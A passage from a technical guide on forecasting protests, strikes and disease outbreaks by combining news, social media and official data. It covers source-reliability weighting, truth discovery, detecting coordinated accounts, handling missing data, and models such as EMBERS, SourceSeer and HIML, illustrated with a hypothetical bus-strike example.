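The forecasts were much less accurate than the classifier. Tuke and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a day with a protest had a higher forecast than a day without one, which is 0.5 for guesswork. The result was 0.83 in Hobart but only 0.60 in Melbourne, where many of the protests involved small groups such as pathology staff or airport workers. When the researchers searched Twitter's archive for those protests, they found very few earlier tweets about them. The groups had probably organised elsewhere, so loosening the strict filters would have made little difference.

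A team can estimate how many relevant posts its filter misses by reading a random sample of the posts it rejects. Suppose the filter accepts 1,000 of 100,000 posts, and 900 of those are relevant. The team reads 500 of the 99,000 rejected posts and finds two relevant ones. That implies the filter missed about 400 relevant posts and has a recall of 900/1,300, or 69%. Because the sample contained only two relevant posts, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 95%. Reading more of the rejected posts that came close to passing, such as those with two keywords, would narrow the range.

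EMBERS filtered its alerts as well as its inputs. It estimated the quality of each alert and suppressed the weak ones, which raised average quality but lowered recall. Between the programme's 12th and 24th months, precision rose from 0.59 to 0.94 while recall fell from 0.80 to 0.65, although recall was back to 0.79 a year later. If a model forecast an unlikely combination of place, cause and group, the software could also move the alert to a nearby city where that combination had been more common. This corrects some errors but can also erase a correct forecast of a town's first protest of a certain kind.

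### Weighting sources by their record

Relevant reports can still be false or one-sided. The simplest way to estimate a source's reliability is to compare its past warnings with events that someone else later confirmed. In Marenga, the team checks three sources against the 260 weeks in its strike list, 26 of which had a strike. It confirms strikes with the bus company's departure log where it can, so that it doesn't judge a source by that source's own reports.

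| Source | Warnings before the 26 strike weeks | Warnings before the 234 quiet weeks | A warning multiplies the odds by | Silence multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union's channel | 20 | 39 | 4.62 | 0.28 |
| State broadcaster | 4 | 2 | 18.0 | 0.85 |
| Rumour account | 13 | 117 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The union's channel warned of a strike before 77% of strike weeks and 17% of quiet ones, and dividing the first figure by the second gives 4.62. The figure for the channel's silence is the share of strike weeks without a warning (23%) divided by the share of quiet weeks without one (83%). If the union and the rumour account both warn of a strike one Sunday and the broadcaster doesn't mention one, the odds of a strike are 1/9 × 4.62 × 0.85 × 1.0 = 0.44, a probability of 30%.

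The broadcaster rarely mentions strikes, so its silence has little effect on the forecast, but a warning has a large effect because the broadcaster almost never gives one without cause. This pattern is common in state media, and a single trust score would hide it. The same broadcaster may report exchange rates accurately, so the team should keep a separate record for each subject.

Small counts make these factors unstable. One more false alarm would cut the broadcaster's factor from 18 to 12. A common precaution is to add one imaginary warning and one imaginary silence to both columns, which here gives (5/28)/(3/236), or 14. This also keeps a new source with one lucky warning from getting an infinite weight.

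*Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Robust and Fast Latent Truth Discovery (2018)* likewise describes a source's reliability by how often it is right about true claims and how often it is wrong about false ones. A team that knew the true rates could combine the sources optimally if their errors were independent.

### SourceSeer

In *SourceSeer*, Rekatsinas, Ghosh and colleagues used news sources' past accuracy to forecast outbreaks of hantavirus, a rare disease that people catch from rodents. They drew on up to 798 sources and tested forecasts for Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Uruguay from January 2013 to March 2014. Their software learned which words tend to appear together at particular times and places. For each source, it then predicted whether the coming week's coverage of a location would resemble hantavirus coverage more than usual, and counted that prediction as a vote for or against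 an outbreak.

The votes get their weights as follows:

1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. For each past week, multiply the source's weight by e^ε if its vote was right and by e^(−ε) if it was wrong, where ε is a small number that sets the speed of learning.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. For a new week, add up the weighted votes and forecast whichever side has more.

SourceSeer had the highest F1 score in most months and issued alerts about eight days before the news reported the outbreaks. A model that counted words such as "hanta" and "ratones" (mice) missed the outbreaks of August and September 2013, because there had been only one outbreak in July and few articles contained the words. SourceSeer also had significantly better precision than a version that pooled all the articles about a place regardless of who published them, with no significant difference in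 recall. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because SourceSeer also modelled each source separately.

When events are rare, the weighting rule can give a source a high weight for being right about quiet weeks. In Marenga, the union's channel was right in 215 weeks and wrong in 45, while the broadcaster was right in 236 and wrong in 24. With ε at 0.05, the broadcaster would end up with 8.2 times the weight of the union's channel, although it missed 22 of the 26 strikes. Keeping separate rates for strike weeks and quiet weeks, as in the table above, avoids this problem.

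### Truth discovery

Sometimes a team has too few confirmed events to grade its sources. Truth discovery methods estimate the facts and the reliability of the sources together. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe the general procedure, which resembles expectation-maximisation:

1. Give every source a starting weight.
2. For each question, choose the answer with the most weight behind it.
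3. Raise the weights of sources that often gave the chosen answers, and lower the others.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Their example has three sources that disagree about the birthplaces of six politicians:

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
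| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

In the survey's example, a majority vote wrongly gives Kenya as Obama's birthplace and produces no majority for Gandhi's. Truth discovery yields all six of Source 2's answers, which are correct.

But the agreements in this table aren't enough to produce that result. Sources 2 and 3 agree with each other three times, and each agrees with Source 1 once. Swapping them would leave the pattern of agreement unchanged, so agreement alone gives no basis for preferring Source 2 to Source 3.

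One confirmed answer can break the tie. Suppose the team knows that Gandhi was born in Porbandar and starts from the majority's answer on the other five questions. The sources then count as right on 2, 5 and 4 of the six. If each source's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right, the weights are −0.69, 1.61 and 0.69. Hawaii now beats Kenya by 1.61 to 0, and Virginia still beats Maryland by 0.92 to 0.69. In Marenga, even a dozen strikes confirmed from the departure log could do the same.

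These methods are also hard to apply to the variety of information on the web because of their assumptions and complicated settings, according to *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), an experimental comparison. A language model's judgment of a document's trustworthiness may not be a good substitute. In a preliminary test in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model rated the trustworthiness of documents before using them to revise its answers to questions about common misconceptions. Its score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. News about strikes might give a different result, but a source's track record seems a better place to start.

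### Coordinated and machine-written reports

Truth discovery gives more credence to claims that sources agree on, and a coordinated campaign can manufacture that agreement. Suppose one person uses fifty accounts to announce a strike in Marenga, and the team's model multiplies the odds of a strike by 1.2 for each account. If the model treats the accounts as independent, it multiplies the odds by 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, which raises the probability from 10% to 99.9%. Treating them as one source raises it only to 12%. Requiring at least 20 retweets would not filter out these posts, because the accounts can retweet each other.

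*SmartMTD* (Fang, 2017) tries to detect such malicious agreement by building networks of the relations between sources. In practice, the most useful signs are often the same rare mistake in several posts, posts made within seconds of each other, and a group of new accounts that have never discussed anything local. None of these proves manipulation, because genuine union members may all post within a minute of a strike vote, and many may have joined the platform that day.

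Language models make copies harder to recognise. The team's test for reprinted articles looks for shared five-word sequences, but a model can write fifty versions of a rumour that share almost none. Comparing meanings with embeddings will catch more of these versions, though it may also merge reports from honest witnesses who saw the same empty terminal. The team therefore needs to trace a claim to its first appearance, count posts that all lead back to one anonymous message as one report, and ask what the original source could have known.

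Tuke and colleagues suggest that bots may still help with predictions, provided the model accounts for them. For example, a union's automated feed of strike notices is more useful than most human posts.

The share of fake accounts varies by platform, language and subject, so a platform-wide estimate isn't much help. The team can check 200 randomly chosen posts from its own feed by hand. If 30 appear to come from coordinated accounts, the estimated share of such posts is 15%, with a 95% range of about 10% to 20%. The team should repeat the check during a dispute, when someone has more reason to interfere.

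The effect of suspicious accounts on the forecast matters more than their share of the total. Before issuing an alert, the team can remove any suspicious group of accounts and run the model again. If the probability falls from 60% to 33%, the alert depends on those accounts, and someone should phone the union before sending the alert to the hospital.

### Google Flu Trends

A source can also become misleading without anyone trying to deceive. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu-related doctor visits in the United States from the volume of certain searches. In early 2013, its estimate was about twice the official figure. Alarming news coverage had probably led healthy people to search for flu symptoms. Google had also changed its search page to suggest related terms, which may have prompted searches users wouldn't otherwise have made. Google stopped publishing the estimates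 in 2015, so systems that had used them as an input, including EMBERS for its flu forecasts, lost that source.

Suppose 1,000 doctor visits used to accompany 5,000 searches and now accompany 10,000. A model that still uses the old ratio will estimate 2,000 visits. The searches still arrive on time and in large numbers, so the error becomes visible only when the official figures come out later and can be compared with the estimate.

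A run of errors in the same direction can give early warning that the signal has changed. If each estimate were equally likely to be too high or too low, eight overestimates in a row would happen by chance only once in 256 times. Errors in neighbouring weeks tend to be alike, so a team should require a longer run before it concludes that the signal has changed. It can then refit the ratio on recent official figures.

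### Access to social media

Twitter, now X, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). EMBERS had relied on public feeds from Twitter and Facebook. In its developers' tests, removing social media lowered recall by 33%, compared with 14% when they removed the other sources instead.

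In the European Union, the Digital Services Act obliges the largest platforms to give researchers access to data. The law covers platforms that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month, and the European Commission added Reddit to the list in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Researchers who need only public data apply to the platform itself, and the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells them to consider this route first in its guidance, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. If researchers need other data, a national regulator must approve them as "vetted" researchers.

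The public route is improving slowly. In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that neither TikTok nor Meta gave researchers adequate access to data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It fined X that December. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision against X established that platforms can't use prices to restrict research, reject people because of their location or employer, or ban scraping by contract.

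X then promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to stop banning them from scraping it. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission gave the company six months to make these changes, so they are due by mid-January 2027 (*Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). A board of national regulators had judged the overall plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit provisions.

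The vetted route opened in October 2025 and has been slower. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). No researcher had obtained data by then, according to an official quoted in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the first day and received a rejection on five of seven points almost four months later. The regulator wanted more evidence of the applicants' status, their independence from commercial interests and their data security.

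Most forecasting teams probably can't use the vetted route, because it is for research on "systemic risks in the EU" (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, *FAQs*, 2025). A university group studying threats to public security in Europe might qualify, but a company that wants to know when to hire coaches almost certainly wouldn't. It would have to pay for access, if the platform sells it, or do without.

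An event dataset can also be discontinued, as ICEWS was in 2023. Its records overlap with POLECAT's by about five years, so a forecaster can compare the two. Suppose ICEWS recorded 40 protests a month in a country during those years and POLECAT recorded 60. Switching a model from ICEWS to POLECAT without adjustment would then introduce a false 50% rise in protests. The forecaster should calculate a separate conversion for each type of event and country, because the two programs don't make the same errors everywhere.

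### Official figures that never appeared

The US government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 left permanent gaps in official statistics, which are usually delayed rather than lost. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) couldn't collect data for its October household survey, so it will never publish an unemployment rate for that month, according to Bloomberg's *BLS Cancels October Jobs Report After Missed Data in Shutdown* (2025). It could still obtain the October payroll figures, which it moved to the November report. BLS explains that the November unemployment rate was slightly less certain than usual, with a standard error 1.06 times the normal size.

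There was also no October release of the consumer price index. According to BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, the agency filled the gap in its calculations by carrying most survey prices forward from September. For rents it used the figures from April, because it visits each group of homes only every six months. BLS rejected more elaborate estimates, partly because an untested last-minute method could have looked like manipulation. Carrying prices forward tends to underestimate them when they are rising.

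The effect on rents lasted until the following spring. BLS normally measures six months of change and takes the sixth root to get a monthly figure. Suppose rents rise steadily by 3% a year, or about 0.25% a month. The carried-forward rents showed no change in October. When BLS returned to the same group of homes in April 2026, its usual calculation spread twelve months of increases over six, giving a monthly rise of 0.49%. A forecasting model's input data would show rents flat in October and rising faster in April, although the true rate never changed.

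The missing values can also cause simpler errors. BLS marks them with a dash in its data feed, and a program might convert the dash to zero and record an unemployment rate of 0%. For seasonal adjustment, BLS later filled October with the geometric mean of the September and November index values. That estimate is reasonable for describing the past, but a test of a forecast dated 1 November shouldn't use it, because nobody had collected the November prices yet.

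### Alarms and fallbacks

A program should check every source before each forecast and stop if something looks wrong. Four alarms cover most of the failures described here.

The volume alarm compares the number of items with the usual number for that day of the week. It should count a newspaper's entire output. A paper that normally runs two transport articles a week will run none in about 14% of weeks by chance, but if its usual 200 articles on all subjects drop to zero, the feed has broken. Each paper needs its own count, or growth at one can hide the loss of another.

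Alarm thresholds should be based on past data, because online activity is very uneven. Tuke and colleagues found an average of 31 tweets pointing to each future day, with a variance of 10,199. Under a standard Poisson model, the variance would be 31 and counts above about 47 would be very rare, so an alarm based on that model would have gone off far too often.

The delay alarm measures how old items are when they arrive and checks whether scheduled releases appear on time. The language alarm tracks each language's share of the texts. If Portuguese falls from 30% to 5%, a collector may have failed or a group of users may have left the platform. This alarm wouldn't have caught EMBERS' faulty Portuguese date rules, so the team still needs to check what share of texts yield a date.

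The error alarm compares each source's forecasts with what happened, but it is slow when events are rare. Suppose the probabilities from the news alone add up to 2.6 strikes over 26 weeks, but six occur. Even if the forecasts were sound, there would be about a 5% chance of six or more strikes, so half a year of data gives only moderate evidence of a problem. Comparing the sources with each other can reveal a problem sooner. If posts about strikes triple for a month while the newspapers and the departure log show nothing unusual, the posts need checking right away.

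Four alarms on each of Marenga's five sources make 20. If each goes off by mistake in 1% of weeks, the team will have about ten false alarms a year, which is manageable. For every real one, it needs a plan that it wrote and tested beforehand:

| Source | Sign of trouble | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Local news | A paper's total output falls by half | Use the other two papers, with weights estimated for that pair |
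| Posts | An abrupt change in volume, language mix or the share of new accounts | Use a model trained without posts, and read the union's website by hand |
| Ministry bulletins | More than two days late | Phone the ministry, and treat the missing fortnight as unknown |
| Fuel prices | The same price for five trading days | Use prices from a second supplier |
| Past strike list | Disagreement with the departure log | Use the log until someone has corrected the list |

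The most important rule is to record a missing source as missing. Suppose posts triple before half of strike weeks and a sixth of quiet ones. A week without a tripling then multiplies the odds of a strike by (1/2)/(5/6), or 0.6. After a newspaper report of a strike vote, the odds in Marenga are 0.5. If the feed of posts then fails and the program treats this as a week without a tripling, the failure alone lowers the odds to 0.3 and the probability of a strike from 33% to 23%.

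A gap in the data is sometimes informative, for example when a government shuts down the internet before a march, so the team's dated log should include the cause of each failure. Unless the model can work with missing inputs, the team also needs a spare version for each source, trained without that source. It can test the alarm and the spare versions by disconnecting one source at a time on a copy of the system, and checking that the alarm sounds and the matching spare version produces a forecast by Sunday evening.

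## Feeding all sources into one statistical model

If social media posts triple after a newspaper reports a strike vote in Marenga, the chance of a strike rises from 33% to 60%, unless people are only sharing the article, in which case it stays at 33%. Early fusion can distinguish these two cases because it fits one model to both sources.

The simplest such model is a logistic regression. The team builds a table with one row per week and one column per input, then estimates a weight for each column:

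log odds of a strike = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *x*₁ is 1 if the papers reported a strike vote and *x*₂ is 1 if posts tripled. Suppose that posts tripled before half of the strike weeks and a sixth of the quiet ones. Those totals are compatible with two very different histories:

| Relation between posts and articles | Weight on the vote | Weight on the posts | Chance of a strike with both |
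|---|---|---|---|
| Linked only through the strikes themselves | 2.08 | 1.61 | 60% |
| Posts tripled in 93% of weeks with a reported vote and 7% of other weeks | 2.08 | 0 | 33% |

The regression can distinguish the two histories, but not reliably with so few strikes. In the second history, only about one of the 26 strikes came after posts tripled without a reported vote, so the weight on posts depends heavily on a single week.

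### The EMBERS regression

EMBERS' volume-based model was of this kind but had hundreds of inputs. It was a regression on tweets, news, exchange rates, Tor use and event data. Ramakrishnan and colleagues counted each protest keyword every day in tweets and, separately, in news and blogs. They also used measures of the number, intensity and tone of events from ICEWS and GDELT.

To choose among so many inputs they used LASSO, which stands for least absolute shrinkage and selection operator. It picks the weights that minimise:

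prediction error + λ(|*b*₁| + |*b*₂| + …)

LASSO penalises every nonzero weight, with λ setting the strength of the penalty, so an input stays in the model only if it reduces the error enough. In an ordinary linear regression with unrelated inputs on the same scale, LASSO moves each weight towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. If λ is 0.1, weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.06 become 0.40, 0.20 and 0.

Over one month, the volume-based model's alerts had an average quality of 2.88 out of 4, while a model that only repeated common combinations of place, cause, group and weekday from the previous three months scored 3.0. The volume-based model did better in Brazil, Mexico and Venezuela, where people discussed protests a lot on Twitter, and worse in Argentina, Colombia and Uruguay. It issued no alerts in the other four countries. These results suggest that adding more sources doesn't guarantee better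 forecasts, though one month is weak evidence and the quality score doesn't account for false alarms.

There are three general difficulties with putting everything in one table.

**A model can have too many inputs for the number of events.** If none of 800 keywords had any real connection with strikes, about 40 would pass a 5% significance test by chance. LASSO reduces this problem but has trouble with inputs that rise and fall together. "Paro" and "huelga" both mean "strike" in Spanish, and a small change in the data can switch which one LASSO keeps. The words it selects are therefore a poor guide to what causes protests.

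**Inputs from different geographical levels.** Tweets may come from a city, event counts from a state and exchange rates from a whole country. If a table has one row per city per day, 100 cities in the same country all get the same exchange rate each day. An ordinary regression assumes that a devaluation changes the log odds of a protest by the same amount in every city, whether or not people there are already angry.

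**Sources that start late or drop out.** The usual way to handle missing data is to delete every row with a missing value. If five sources are each missing in a random 10% of weeks, only 59% of weeks are complete (0.9⁵). Deleting the rest would leave about 15 of Marenga's 26 strikes. Some gaps are only delays, and a nowcast may be enough for those, but others are permanent.

### Letting national conditions change the meaning of local posts

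Zhao, Ye and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Incomplete Multi-source Feature Learning for Spatiotemporal Event Forecasting* (2016), proposed a model called HIML that addresses all three difficulties. Several of them had worked on EMBERS. The model uses inputs *x* from the city, *s* from the state and *c* from the country. Leaving out the error terms, its equations for the log odds of an event are:

City: log odds = α₀ + Σᵢ αᵢ*xᵢ*

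State: αᵢ = βᵢ₀ + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ*sⱼ*

Country: βᵢⱼ = *w*ᵢⱼ₀ + Σₖ *w*ᵢⱼₖ*cₖ*

The city equation is an ordinary regression, except that its weights aren't fixed. They depend on conditions in the state, and that dependence itself varies with conditions in the country. Substituting the lower equations into the upper one gives:

log odds = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ *w*ᵢⱼₖ*xᵢsⱼcₖ*

Each sum starts at zero, and *x*₀, *s*₀ and *c*₀ all equal 1. The weights form a three-dimensional array, or tensor. A weight with one non-zero index multiplies a single input, such as posts in a city, while a weight with two or three non-zero indices multiplies a product of inputs from different levels, called an interaction.

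Suppose Marenga's team has one city input, whether posts about the buses tripled, and one national input, whether diesel rose by more than 5% in a month. The fitted model is:

log odds = −2.5 + 0.4 × posts + 0.3 × diesel + 1.4 × posts × diesel

| | Diesel steady | Diesel up |
|---|---|---|
| Posts normal | 8% | 10% |
| Posts tripled | 11% | 40% |

When diesel prices are steady, a burst of posts is mostly passengers complaining about late buses and barely changes the forecast. The same burst is a serious warning when diesel prices are up, perhaps because drivers and passengers are arguing about wages and fares. Without the interaction term, the forecast with both signals would be only 14%.

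Interactions make the shortage of events worse because they add so many weights. With 982 keywords at city level, 20 types of event at state level and five national series, the tensor has 983 × 21 × 6, or 123,858, weights. HIML therefore allows an interaction only if all its parts are also in the model. For example, the product of posts, state news and diesel can have a weight only if each of the three inputs and each pair of them also has one. This rule is called strong hierarchy. Without it, forecasts could depend on the arbitrary choice of where the diesel price scale starts, because moving that point turns part of an interaction between posts and diesel into a plain effect of posts, which the model might not include.

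HIML enforces the rule by penalising weights in groups. The penalty for a group is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Suppose an interaction has a weight of 0.5. Adding a weight of 0.01 for one of its parts raises the group's penalty by only 0.0001, compared with 0.01 in LASSO. Because the parts add so little penalty once the interaction is in the model, they are included too. If nothing in the group is useful, all its weights become zero.

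Because each weight belongs to several groups, the penalty is hard to minimise directly. The algorithm gives each family of groups its own copy of the weights, solves the resulting easier problems separately and pulls the copies together until they agree. It cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution, because the problem has none.

### One set of weights for each missing pattern

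A missing pattern is the particular set of sources that is absent over a stretch of time. HIML divides the training period into blocks, so that the same sources are absent throughout each block. The training data for Latin American protests had three main blocks:

| Dates in 2013 | Days | Tweets | ICEWS | Exchange rates and Tor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April to 10 July | 101 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
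| 11 July to 20 October | 102 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 21 October to 31 December | 72 | Yes | Yes | No |

Deleting incomplete days would leave little more than a third of the period. (The paper puts the missing share at only 3%, presumably because it counts individual values, most of which are tweet keywords.)

A missing national input also removes every interaction that contains it. In the Marenga example, a tripling of posts adds 0.4 to the log odds when diesel is steady and 1.8 when it is up. If the diesel price is missing, the model has to use a weight in between. If diesel is up in a quarter of weeks, regardless of the posts, the right weight is about 0.9. No single weight would suit both the weeks with a price and the weeks without one, so HIML estimates a separate set of weights for each pattern of missing inputs.

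HIML fits the sets of weights jointly because some blocks are short, and estimating each set from its own block alone would waste data. It groups the weights for the same input across all the blocks. Suppose one keyword has a weight of 0.6 in the first block and 0.8 in the second. The penalty for that group is √(0.36 + 0.64), or 1.0. If these weights belonged to two different keywords, one in each block, the total penalty would be 0.6 + 0.8, or 1.4. The penalty therefore favours inputs that are useful in several blocks, but still lets their weights differ in size. One drawback is that the average error in each block counts equally, so a block of five days influences the model as much as one of a hundred.

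The original version also has no weights for a combination of missing sources that wasn't in its training data. Five sources can be present or absent in 32 combinations, so a new one will turn up sooner or later. Zhao, Gao and colleagues, in *Spatio-Temporal Event Forecasting Using Incremental Multi-Source Feature Learning* (2021), added an online version that updates the model with each batch of new data and creates a set of weights for each new combination. They proved that leaving out combinations that haven't occurred yet doesn't change the best solution for the others. A team still needs a fallback for the first days of a new combination, when there is almost no data to fit.

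### How well HIML worked

The protest test covered nine countries. The models trained on data from April to December 2013 and then predicted, for each city and day of 2014, whether MITRE's Gold Standard Report would list a protest there for the next day. The measure is the area under the curve, on which random guessing scores 0.5. Tuke and colleagues used the same measure for Australian cities.

The most informative comparison is with a simple vote, which used a separate logistic regression for each geographical level and forecast a protest if most of the regressions did. The researchers also deleted data at random to test how missing data affected the models. The figures below for 70% missing data come from the 2021 paper and are averages over ten random deletions.

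| Country | LASSO, 3% missing | Vote, 3% missing | HIML, 3% missing | Vote, 70% missing | HIML, 70% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0.527 | 0.507 | 0.587 | 0.532 | 0.564 |
| Brazil | 0.748 | 0.732 | 0.835 | 0.831 | 0.826 |
| Chile | 0.562 | 0.615 | 0.571 | 0.464 | 0.561 |
| Colombia | 0.803 | 0.808 | 0.817 | 0.841 | 0.815 |
| El Salvador | 0.315 | 0.777 | 0.719 | 0.803 | 0.705 |
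| Mexico | 0.782 | 0.804 | 0.797 | 0.791 | 0.791 |
| Paraguay | 0.557 | 0.734 | 0.748 | 0.747 | 0.728 |
| Uruguay | 0.469 | 0.726 | 0.854 | 0.874 | 0.835 |
| Venezuela | 0.807 | 0.785 | 0.749 | 0.655 | 0.771 |

With 3% of the data missing, HIML was the best of the 2016 paper's six methods in five countries and fourth in Venezuela. It averaged 0.742, against 0.721 for the vote and 0.619 for LASSO. The LASSO model discarded every incomplete row, so the gap between it and HIML doesn't show how much the interactions contributed. With 70% missing, the vote did better than HIML in five countries and practically tied with it in Mexico, but HIML's average was still slightly higher because the vote did badly in Chile and Venezuela.

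The 2016 paper had reported a score of 0.389 for HIML in Chile with 70% of the data missing, which is worse than guessing. That score probably came from an unlucky choice of which data to delete, since the average over ten deletions was 0.561. The online version was the best method in seven countries when 3% of the data was missing, but in only two when 70% was missing.

Missing data sometimes improved results, as when LASSO's score in Uruguay rose from 0.469 to 0.650 with 70% of the data missing. Zhao and colleagues explain that extra training data can make predictions worse when the test period differs from the training period, which is common with social events. Nine months of 2013, including the huge Brazilian protests of June, may have been a poor guide to 2014 in several countries.

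None of the methods in either paper used only each city's past rate of protests. A model can get a high area under the curve by giving capitals higher forecasts than small towns every day, even if it can't predict when protests will happen. The scores therefore don't show how much the combined sources improved on past rates alone.

HIML's results for influenza in the United States were more convincing. The task was to predict which states would have a high level of flu activity the following week, using tweets from the state, doctors' reports from the region and national hospitalisation rates. The models were trained on data from 2011 to 2013 and again tested on 2014. With 21% of the data missing, HIML scored 0.937, against 0.918 for LASSO and 0.904 for the vote. With 70% missing, HIML still scored 0.937, while LASSO fell to 0.764 and the vote scored 0.906. Training took 14 minutes for HIML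 and about half a minute for the vote. Some of the data were missing in a regular pattern, because the hospital data cover only the flu season, and separate weights make most sense for patterns of this kind.

### Filling the gaps

A simpler approach is imputation, which means filling in missing values before fitting the model. Zhao and colleagues note that it works well when few values are missing and less well when many are. How the team fills the gap also matters. Suppose the papers in Marenga report a strike vote and the feed of posts fails. In the first history above, where posts and articles are linked only through strikes, the options give:

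| Treatment of the missing posts | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Enter zero, as if posts hadn't tripled | 23% |
| Enter 0.2, the share of all weeks in which posts tripled | 29% |
| Try both possibilities and average the forecasts | 33% |
| Use a model fitted without posts | 33% |

The third option is a small case of multiple imputation. After a reported vote, posts triple 28% of the time. The forecast would be 60% if they had tripled and 23% if they hadn't, so weighting these by 28% and 72% gives 33%. Entering the share of all cases in which posts triple, with or without a vote, is wrong because a vote makes a tripling more likely.

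Carrying the last value forward is reasonable for a diesel price over a weekend, but it can hide a dead feed for months. Filling a gap with a later value is worse because it lets information from after the forecast date into a test meant to imitate real forecasting (leakage).

Another option is to enter zero and add a missingness flag, a column that is 1 whenever the source is absent. The regression can then learn from past gaps how to correct the forecast, and can treat an informative gap, such as an internet shutdown, as evidence. But a flag can easily pick up unrelated changes that happen during the gap. In the protest data, exchange rates and Tor figures were both missing from late October to the end of December 2013, so a flag for them would have marked that period and absorbed any change in protests during it. A single flag also leaves the weights on the other sources unchanged, although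 news should often count for more when social media posts are missing.

### Choosing a model by what has arrived

A team can also train several models on different sets of inputs and use the best one whose inputs have all arrived. *MSWEP V3* (Wang, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) describes a global rainfall system that does this. Each of its 18 "model stacks" is a chain of four models, built from decision trees, that estimate daily rainfall, divide it into shorter periods and correct its variability. The stacks are numbered roughly from most to least accurate, except that the reference stack comes first. For each grid cell and hour, the system uses the lowest-numbered stack whose inputs are available.

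The estimate for a given hour improves as more data come in. The score below combines correlation, average error and variability, and is 1 for a perfect estimate.

| Time after the rain | Main inputs | Stack | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two hours | One infrared satellite product | 18 | 0.33 |
| Several hours | A weather analysis and two better satellite products | 7 | 0.77 |
| About five days | ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and the same two satellite products | 1 | 0.69 |

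A stack that used all of these inputs scored 0.78. The final stack seems to be worse than the one it replaces, though the scores cover different periods, so the comparison isn't exact. The researchers switched mainly for consistency. Stack 1 can cover every year since 2000, and they wanted recent figures to be comparable with old ones. A team that only wants the best forecast for next week would choose differently.

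This approach has an important advantage over HIML because each model can train on more dates. A model for periods without satellite data can also train on recent years that have them, by ignoring the satellite data. In Marenga, a version without posts can use all 260 weeks, including those with posts. HIML learns its weights for each pattern of missing data only from dates with that pattern, apart from what the joint penalty shares between patterns. The advantage disappears if the reason for the gap also changes how the remaining data relate to events, as an internet shutdown might.

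Switching models can create false jumps. Wang and colleagues deal with this in the historical record by adjusting each stack's output to match the distribution of the reference stack's output. A forecaster of strikes shouldn't copy this step, because a model without posts has less information and its probabilities ought to be less extreme. Stretching its highest forecast from 33% to 60% to match the full model would make it overconfident. The team should instead check that strikes follow about 30% of each version's 30% forecasts.

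The rainfall system labels every file with the number of the stack that produced it, a practice worth copying. If the chance of a strike falls from 60% to 33% on a Sunday when the feed of posts failed, the hospital needs to know that the fall came from a change of model. Spare versions that each leave out one source, plus one that uses only past strikes, would cover nearly every failure, so Marenga doesn't need all 32 combinations.

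### Trees and conflict models with many inputs

Decision trees find interactions without anyone listing them. A tree can split the weeks by whether diesel rose, then split only the weeks with a rise by whether posts tripled, which reproduces the Marenga example. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a different sample of the data. XGBoost grows trees in sequence, so that each corrects the errors of those before it. It can also learn which branch to use when a value is missing, so it doesn't need complete rows. Trees can still overfit badly when events are scarce.

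Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, used tree-based models to forecast deaths from armed conflict in 13,110 grid cells in Africa and the Middle East, 3 to 14 months ahead. They used every input supplied by VIEWS, a conflict early-warning project, including past conflict, geography, natural resources, population, climate, vegetation and some economic data. Fewer than 0.4% of the monthly observations had any deaths, so one model estimated whether there would be deaths and another estimated how many. In early tests, logistic regression was two to three times worse than the tree-based models at estimating whether there would be deaths.

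The trees improved modestly on simple methods, which used only past deaths or forecast no deaths anywhere. Their error, measured by the continuous ranked probability score, was about 10% lower than the best simple method's in 2018, but only 0.3% lower in 2022. Mittermaier and colleagues argue that small differences in this score can reflect sizeable differences in quality, because nearly all cells are peaceful and easy to forecast. Their simulations support this, and the model ranked first at grid level in VIEWS' live evaluation. But the comparison with simple methods doesn't separate the effect of the extra inputs from that of the trees. Past conflict is usually the most informative input, and a good model that uses only past conflict can be hard to outperform.

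The same study offers a way to use sources that exist only in some places. The researchers divided the area into six regions, each with at least 1,000 monthly observations of deaths, and trained a separate model for each. For each region, they then used either the regional model or the general one, whichever had done better over the previous three years. This was about as accurate as using the general model alone. A regional model could therefore include a source such as a local radio archive without requiring the same data from every other country. The researchers haven't yet tested such additions.

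*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025) also forecasts conflict deaths, using 123 inputs for each country or 104 for each grid cell. The model multiplies each input by a "gate" that can fall to zero. An elastic net penalizes the gates, combining LASSO's penalty with one on their squared values, which makes an arbitrary choice between similar inputs less likely. The gated inputs then go into a small neural network. The country version has 888,180 parameters, and the researchers train a separate model for each country on fewer than 430 months of data, because the data start only in 1990.

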